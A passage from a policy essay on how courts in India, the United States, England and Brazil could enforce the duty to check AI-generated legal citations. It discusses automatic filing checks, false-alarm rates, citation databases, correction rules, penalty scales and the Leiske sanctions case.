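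Several commentators want evidence about the tools courts already have. Mishra and colleagues found no published assessment of the error rates of SUVAS, which translates judgments, or SUPACE, which helps judges examine case records. The draft would give courts a year to review existing tools for compliance but would not require them to measure results. The advocates' association wants audits of existing tools before the new rules take effect.

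The Court extended the comment deadline from 20 June to 15 July. On 31 July, the law minister told Parliament that policies of the Supreme Court and the respective High Courts govern the use of AI tools. Jagran still called the regulations a draft on 24 November, and no report of their adoption had appeared by early December.

### What local rules are good for

High Courts have some good reasons to want their own rules. A transcription tool that works well in Malayalam, Kerala's main language, may do badly in Punjabi, so courts elsewhere could be wrong to rely on a single national approval. An urban court with reliable internet can introduce electronic checks that would halt work in a rural court whenever its connection failed.

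Local rules can also arrive sooner. Kerala issued its policy in July 2025, almost a year before the Supreme Court published its draft. If Kerala had waited for the national rules, its district judges might still have no policy. Courts can also learn from each other's approaches if they record their results in the same way. Researchers could compare Kerala with Punjab and Haryana to see whether a ban reduces false citations in judgments or just makes judges hide their use of AI.

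High Courts need freedom to decide who looks up a citation and with what equipment, but there is little reason to let them decide whether anyone has to, because an invented Supreme Court case is false in every state. Incident reports also need a common format, because nobody can compare 25 High Courts if each counts different things. The draft puts some of its flexibility in the wrong place, since a Chief Justice could delay the reporting rules.

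### The United States, England and Brazil

American courts have the most dispersed rules. Congress has authorised the US Supreme Court to make procedural rules, including Rule 11, for the lower federal courts. Changing one usually takes two or three years of committee work and public comment. Each federal appeals court and each of the 94 federal trial courts can add local rules, and individual judges can issue standing orders that apply only to their own cases.

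Individual judges can act quickly. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring a certificate about generative AI in May 2023, within days of the first news reports about *Mata*. But lawyers have to look up each judge's requirements. Rule 83 of the federal civil rules gives them some protection, because a judge generally can't penalise someone for breaking a standing order unless that person had actual notice of it in the case.

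The US Supreme Court can't write procedural rules for state courts, but a state's highest court often can. Florida's constitution lets its supreme court make rules for every state court and control lawyer discipline. That court replaced its trial courts' conflicting AI orders with a single rule that took effect 18 days later. Under California's looser arrangement, the Judicial Council requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt their own policies, as Dave notes.

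In England and Wales, a single set of rules, the Civil Procedure Rules, covers the County Court, the High Court and civil cases in the Court of Appeal. National regulators also discipline barristers and solicitors. But criminal courts, family courts, tribunals and the UK Supreme Court have their own rules. The false citations in *Harber* and *Zzaman* both appeared in a tax tribunal, so a new direction under the Civil Procedure Rules would not have applied to either case.

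England's common rules also take time to change. The Civil Justice Council's working group produced its recommendation on AI 21 months after the Council agreed to set up the group. The ruling in *Ayinde* came well before then, which illustrates how a court can clarify a duty quickly even when changing the rules is slow.

Brazil is the closest comparison to India's draft. A 2004 constitutional amendment created the National Council of Justice to supervise the administration of both state and federal courts, so the council had clear authority to issue its binding AI rules. Dave writes that India's draft is the only binding national code among the instruments he compares, and Mishra and colleagues say they know of no judicial AI framework as centralised. Neither response considers Brazil, whose example suggests that India's draft is weak more because it lacks a legal basis than because it is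 national in scope.

Brazil's arrangement also has drawbacks. A badly written national rule affects nearly every court at once. The Supreme Federal Court is outside the council's authority and can review its decisions, and the national bar association is responsible for disciplining lawyers.

| System | Who can make a general rule | Where it does not apply | Who disciplines lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
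| US federal courts | US Supreme Court, under an act of Congress | State courts | State authorities, and federal courts for lawyers who appear before them |
| Florida | Florida Supreme Court | Federal courts in Florida | Florida Supreme Court |
| England and Wales | Civil Procedure Rule Committee | Criminal and family courts, tribunals, the UK Supreme Court | National regulators |
| Brazil | National Council of Justice | Supreme Federal Court | National bar association |
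| India, under the draft | Apex Body | Any High Court whose Chief Justice sets no start date | State bar councils |

India could not easily copy Brazil. A council with power over the High Courts would probably need a constitutional amendment, and the Supreme Court might strike that amendment down. In 2015 the Court struck down an amendment that would have created a national commission to appoint judges, because it threatened judicial independence. A council made up mainly of judges might fare better, but the High Courts would still have to give up powers.

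Florida's approach would be no easier, because the Supreme Court of India controls neither the High Courts' procedures nor the discipline of lawyers. It would need the agreement of the High Courts, and of whoever makes the rules for each tribunal, to put the same duty to check citations into every court's rules. It would also need the bar councils' cooperation to attach predictable professional penalties to that duty.

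## Which procedures would make the duty to check enforceable?

Even if every Indian court adopted the same duty to check citations, someone would still have to detect breaches. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer for AI errors and recalled its conclusion that existing rules were enough to deter misuse without a special AI rule. Most of the experts Thomson Reuters interviewed also saw no need for sweeping new rules.

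Lawyers may not need another duty, but courts could do more to detect breaches, identify who is responsible and make the consequences predictable.

| Procedure | Main purpose | Where courts have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic citation check at filing | Detection | Proposal only, though South Korea has a manual lookup |
| Links and a record of who checked | Detection, identifying who is responsible | A Delaware judge ordered a similar record from one litigant |
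| Chance to correct | Encouraging people to report errors | Oregon and several federal courts |
| Published penalties | Clear duty, predictable consequence | Oregon |
| Automatic referral above a threshold | Predictable consequence | Mostly a proposal |
| Independent check before judgment | Detection | Some American judges' chambers |
| Court's own record of AI use | Identifying who is responsible | Brazil and Kerala |

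### Checking every citation at filing

An electronic filing system could look up each citation in an official database and flag cases it can't find and case names that don't match their citation numbers. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts explore such screening. In their results, published in May 2026, GPT-5 with search tools caught every non-existent citation and 97 percent of mismatched names. It also found more than ten typos in appeal briefs from before 2022, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

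No court appears to check every citation automatically at filing. South Korea comes closest. In February 2026 its judiciary added a tool to a public portal for checking whether a case number exists, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026). But lawyers don't have to use it, and careless ones are the least likely to. In June a Seoul judge said fake cases had become so common that they now appeared in the main text of judgments instead of the footnotes. The tool also wouldn't have stopped a lawyer in Ulsan who used Google Gemini and cited a real but unrelated Supreme Court decision.

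Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* proposes a compulsory citation check within India's e-filing system, which had received more than 9.2 million cases by September 2025. The software would confirm that each cited case exists and contains the quoted passage. If a citation failed, the court would still accept the filing, but the judge would see a warning before the hearing. The warning would help district judges, who have about 14 to 17 minutes per case on a hearing day.

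The article is too optimistic in suggesting that text matching could also confirm a decision's *ratio*, the reasoning that makes it binding. A simple program can compare a quotation word for word, but a person or a language model has to interpret the judgment to tell whether a paraphrase is fair. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides 3,396 claims for testing models on this harder task. A quarter are supported by the decision, half are contradicted by it, and the rest are plausible additions that the decision doesn't mention, such as a trial judge's name. Courts would need software that can distinguish a false claim from one it can't confirm.

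False alarms could make a filing check useless. In an invented example, a court receives 10,000 citations, 1 percent are false, and the software catches 95 percent of the false ones. The table shows how much the check's usefulness depends on the share of genuine citations that the software flags by mistake.

| Genuine citations flagged by mistake | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Chance that an honest brief with 30 citations gets a flag |
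|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95 | 297 | 24% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 90% | 3% |

In the first row, most honest lawyers would get a warning, and court staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A self-represented party who got one might delete a genuine case that would have won the argument. The system should therefore never reject a filing automatically. It should let the filer correct a typo immediately or answer the warning with a link or a copy of the case. This would also save judges some time. One judge in South Korea complained that reviews take a long time because a case that seems not to exist may only be a typing mistake.

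Cost is another reason to start with a simple lookup. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each short excerpt in Liu and colleagues' test, so running a full AI check on every brief could be expensive. A court could look up every citation and run the full AI check only on a sample, or on the cited cases that matter most to the ruling.

The best objection to software checks of citations is that lawyers may treat a pass as permission not to read the case. Damien Charlotin, who is testing his own checking tool, told AFP that he couldn't guarantee it would make no mistakes. A court's software should therefore report that a case "exists" rather than that it is "verified".

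### Why courts need a free and complete database first

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the database. In the Princeton test, some came from gaps in CourtListener. Hicks describes free tools that CourtListener's operator, the nonprofit Free Law Project, builds for checking AI's work against court records. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced another tool for lawyers in October, and ABA Journal reports a growing market in such products. But none of these tools can confirm a decision missing from the records they search.

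Because CanLII is free, Canadian courts can reasonably expect even self-represented parties to check whether a case exists. But Liu and colleagues noted in May that CanLII did not let AI agents search it. A court that wants automatic checks needs a database that both software and people can search.

Courts also need a standard way to number cases. Private publishers give the same decision different references, and a program may have only one of them on record. England's senior courts solve this by giving each judgment a reference made up of the year, the court and a serial number. They also number the paragraphs, so readers can find a passage even in free databases that lack official page numbers. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India could tell that three quotations were false because the cited paragraphs did not exist.

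The main cost is publishing old decisions and removing private information from them. Some family and criminal judgments will have to stay confidential, so a filer who cites one would need to give the judge a copy. If courts instead approved only subscription databases, filers would have to pay to prove that the cases they cite exist.

### Links, copies and a record of who checked

A court could also require a link to every cited case. This adds little work for the filer, since anyone who has read the case has already opened it, and it saves the opponent a search. A link to an official database is safer than a copy supplied by the filer. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the cited cases in *Mata*, the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written.

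A link doesn't show whether anyone read the case, so lawyers could also record the database used for each authority, who read the case and when. No court appears to require this in every filing, but Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, ordered something similar from a self-represented man whose motion contained several incorrect citations. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) denied the motion and warned him. In any later filing prepared with AI, he had to swear which tool he had used and for which passages, and confirm that a person had checked that each authority supported the point.

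If no one records the checks on a filing when they are made, a court has to rely on what people say after they are caught. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US government lawyer who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without mentioning that the quotations came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. A dated record of who had checked the quotations would have made his explanation harder to give.

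Lawyers could keep these records in their own files and produce them only if someone found an error. This would spare the court more paperwork and protect confidential work. Some people will fill in the record without reading anything, as LoDuca did with his declaration, but a false entry is a specific lie about who read a case and when, which is easier to prove than a general lack of care.

### A chance to correct the filing

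Judges often let a lawyer replace a filing that cites fake cases. In *Ringo*, Lagesen struck the brief but allowed 28 days for a new one. If the same lawyer wrote it, he had to certify that he had drafted it without generative AI and had read every source it cited. Lagesen (2026) did more for the opponent in *Williams v. Honl*, where the court made the lawyers at fault pay the opponent fees and gave the opponent 49 days to answer the amended brief.

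A chance to correct mistakes also gives lawyers a reason to report their own. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had quickly disclosed his AI errors and taken full responsibility. The chance to correct mistakes can also protect clients. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* describes *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, in which the Sixth Circuit reprimanded a lawyer over invented quotations and gave the defendant a new lawyer.

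But if correcting a filing carries no penalty, a lawyer can file unchecked work and fix only what the opponent catches. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes ending Rule 11's 21-day protection for filings that contain hallucinated law. There is a good case for this, because the protection can keep the judge from learning about the fabricated law. Judges could still reduce the fine for a prompt correction, as long as the lawyer pays the opponent's costs and tells the court.

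The correction also has to be complete. Barago describes a case in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed several correction notices without fixing everything the defendant had identified. In March 2026 the court sanctioned them, finding that they had "resorted to a blame game".

In a worse example from *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer's opponents reported in January that his brief contained false quotations and misstatements of law. He filed a corrected version the next day, but Will found that he had only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations.

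A court that allows corrections should require the lawyer to reread every authority in the filing, including those nobody has questioned, and list every correction made.

### Starting penalties and automatic referral

Oregon's appeal court already publishes its penalty rates for false citations and quotations. A public notice from Oregon Courts also makes the duty clearer by requiring anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI to verify that the cases exist, that they contain the quotations, and that any paraphrase is "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says". This last standard allows for honest disagreement about a difficult judgment, which India's zero-tolerance rule may not.

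Published rates haven't stopped judges from considering the circumstances. When the court reduced the fine in *Doiban*, the judge noted that the lawyer had serious health issues, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. The federal judge who borrowed the rates in *Couvrette* also dismissed the case, partly because the evidence suggested the client had taken part, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports.

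A rate per citation is easy to apply, but judges elsewhere seem to care more about how the lawyer behaved, so a scale could start from that behaviour instead. The amounts below are invented to show how such a scale might work. The lawyer would pay the opponent's costs in every case.

| What the lawyer did | Starting fine | Referral to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to check, then reported the error before anyone else noticed | None | No |
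| Failed to check, then corrected everything after a warning | $2,000 | Only for a second offence |
| Defended the fakes or filed more after a warning | $10,000 | Yes |
| Lied to the court about what happened | $20,000 | Yes |

The first row gives lawyers a reason to come forward, and the last two depend less on the judge's sympathy. Judges could still adjust the fine for someone who couldn't afford it. The opponent's costs and the threat of referral partly address Judge Clarke's worry that lawyers will budget for a known fine.

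Whether a lawyer is referred for discipline now depends mostly on the judge. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, as described in *Gardner v. Combs*, a lawyer had to report his own sanction to disciplinary boards in three states. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania didn't refer the two lawyers in its case for discipline, provided they complied with its order. Either approach may be reasonable, but a lawyer can't predict which one a judge will choose.

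At current numbers, automatic referral would not overwhelm regulators with minor mistakes. Vaquill lists 361 American entries involving lawyers in about nine months of 2026, or roughly seven per state, and a threshold like the one in the table would exclude many of them. A more serious weakness is that other lawyers still won't know what to expect unless regulators publish the outcomes of referrals.

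### Simpler rules for people without lawyers

Courts already tend to be lenient with self-represented parties. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that AI mistakes led to sanctions or warnings in at least 13 New York cases in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a large fine. In May the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) imposed a $500 fine for several fabricated citations on a plaintiff who apparently had no lawyer. It fines lawyers the same amount for a single fabricated citation.

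A simpler rule would make this leniency predictable. The first time someone cited fake cases, the judge would ignore them, explain how to look up a real one and let the person file again. Anyone who cited fake cases again after that warning would have to pay the opponent's costs. The Oregon plaintiff had admitted knowing that her research methods could produce fake cases, so she would have had a weak claim to a second chance without a penalty.

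But people need the explanation before they file. Liu and colleagues found that courts' guides for self-represented parties, such as New Jersey's from December 2024, did not mention AI. They recommend that these guides explain the risk and the penalties and link to tools for checking citations. This would cost courts very little. An automatic check at filing would help these parties even more, because they could remove a fake case before it harmed anyone.

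The best objection is that the opponent loses the same time whether or not the person who cited a fake case had a lawyer. That is a good reason to order costs after a warning. But a fine for a first offence would do little to help people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. New York's model rule already requires people without lawyers to sign the same certificate as lawyers, a burden that Williams says falls on those least able to bear it.

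### Before a judgment issues

Judges also need to check the citations that parties give them. In March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a dispute over custody of a dog.

The safest procedure is for someone other than the drafter to open every authority cited in a ruling. Staff could skip this check, as they skipped the reviews in Neals's and Wingate's chambers, so a court could program its filing system to reject a ruling until a second person records that the check is complete.

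This takes staff time, and most Indian district judges have no law clerk. A High Court could instead employ a small team to check rulings for many judges, starting with cases that affect someone's liberty or home, though nobody appears to have tried this.

Some courts are testing software that could help with the checking. South Korea's judiciary has given judges a guidebook with AI prompts for detecting false precedents. Los Angeles County's main trial court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026, and Riverside County is testing it too, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The tool drafts orders and research memos. Hoodline (2026) reports that the tool also checks citations and that Learned Hand has a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court.

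Learned Hand says it tests the tool for accuracy, but it had published no results when the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, carried the CalMatters report. No court appears to have published an evaluation of citation-checking software in daily use. Williams argues that trial judges and legal aid clinics shouldn't have to measure AI's reliability themselves. A court system could measure it for them by inserting false citations into old rulings and counting how many the software and the staff catch.

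A court should be especially cautious when one product both writes an order and checks it, because a model that misread a precedent while drafting could misread it again while checking. A different product, or a person reading the precedent itself, would be more likely to notice the error.

Litigants in the California pilots aren't told when a judge uses the tool, so they can't ask how the judge checked its work. The court should at least record which tool a judge or clerk used and keep its output. LegRAA, a research assistant for Indian judges, already keeps audit records of its recommendations, according to Law and Other Things. Judges may fear that these records would expose their private deliberations, but a court could keep the records sealed unless an appeal court or disciplinary body needed them.

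When court decisions are free to read, outsiders can find errors that these checks miss. In August 2026 an organisation audited decisions of Canada's Federal Court and found dozens of inaccurate citations (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). The chief justice promised to review the cases. An inaccurate citation may be an ordinary mistake, so the audit doesn't show how often judges relied on AI.

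When a court confirms an error, it should leave the ruling online with a dated note explaining what was wrong and whether it affected the result, rather than take the ruling down as Neals and Wingate did. Open correction gives losing parties a reason to appeal. In India, where even an "iota" of fake precedent can undo a decision, a judge who published such a note could give the losing party a new hearing. A rule that harmless errors do not undo a decision would make it easier for judges to admit them.

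### Why a law firm's policy can fail

The lawyer who removed the quotation marks in *Leiske* was Richard Rollo, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger and chair of its AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that Rollo was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and shorten arguments in the brief. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. In his first letter to the court, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

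The firm had done much of what courts and regulators recommend. Under its policy of July 2025, an experienced lawyer had to check anything AI produced for mistakes. More than 200 of the firm's employees had also taken training in AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief.

In July 2026 Will ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she shouldn't sanction them. She wanted to know who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the staff had used and whether Rollo had read the cases before "correcting" the brief. The firm also had to describe its policies and safeguards. Rollo and the firm apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

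On 13 November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because its policy and training amounted to "exceptional circumstances", which under the court's rules can relieve a firm of joint responsibility. She didn't order him to take a course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own training.

Rollo clearly knew the rules, so more training would not have helped. The firm needed a way to stop a partner from filing an unchecked brief. For example, the staff who submit documents to the court could refuse any brief without a record showing who had opened each cited case. The signing lawyer would still have to read the authorities, because Will held that nobody can delegate that duty. Any later change to the legal argument, including one made by AI, would require a new check.

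Such a rule adds time to every filing and may be awkward to apply to a senior partner. Lawyers who practise alone would also find it difficult to follow, because they have nobody else to do the second check. They could still run the brief through citation software and keep the same record, but they would have to catch any misread cases themselves.

Will's decision to spare the firm was fair in one respect, because the firm had made a real effort and Rollo had ignored its policy. But the decision also gives other firms a reason to stop at a policy and a training course, which are cheaper than a control that delays filings. Judges could avoid this by asking a firm for evidence that its lawyers followed the policy, such as the checking records for a random sample of recent briefs. A firm that could produce those records would have a much stronger case for being spared.
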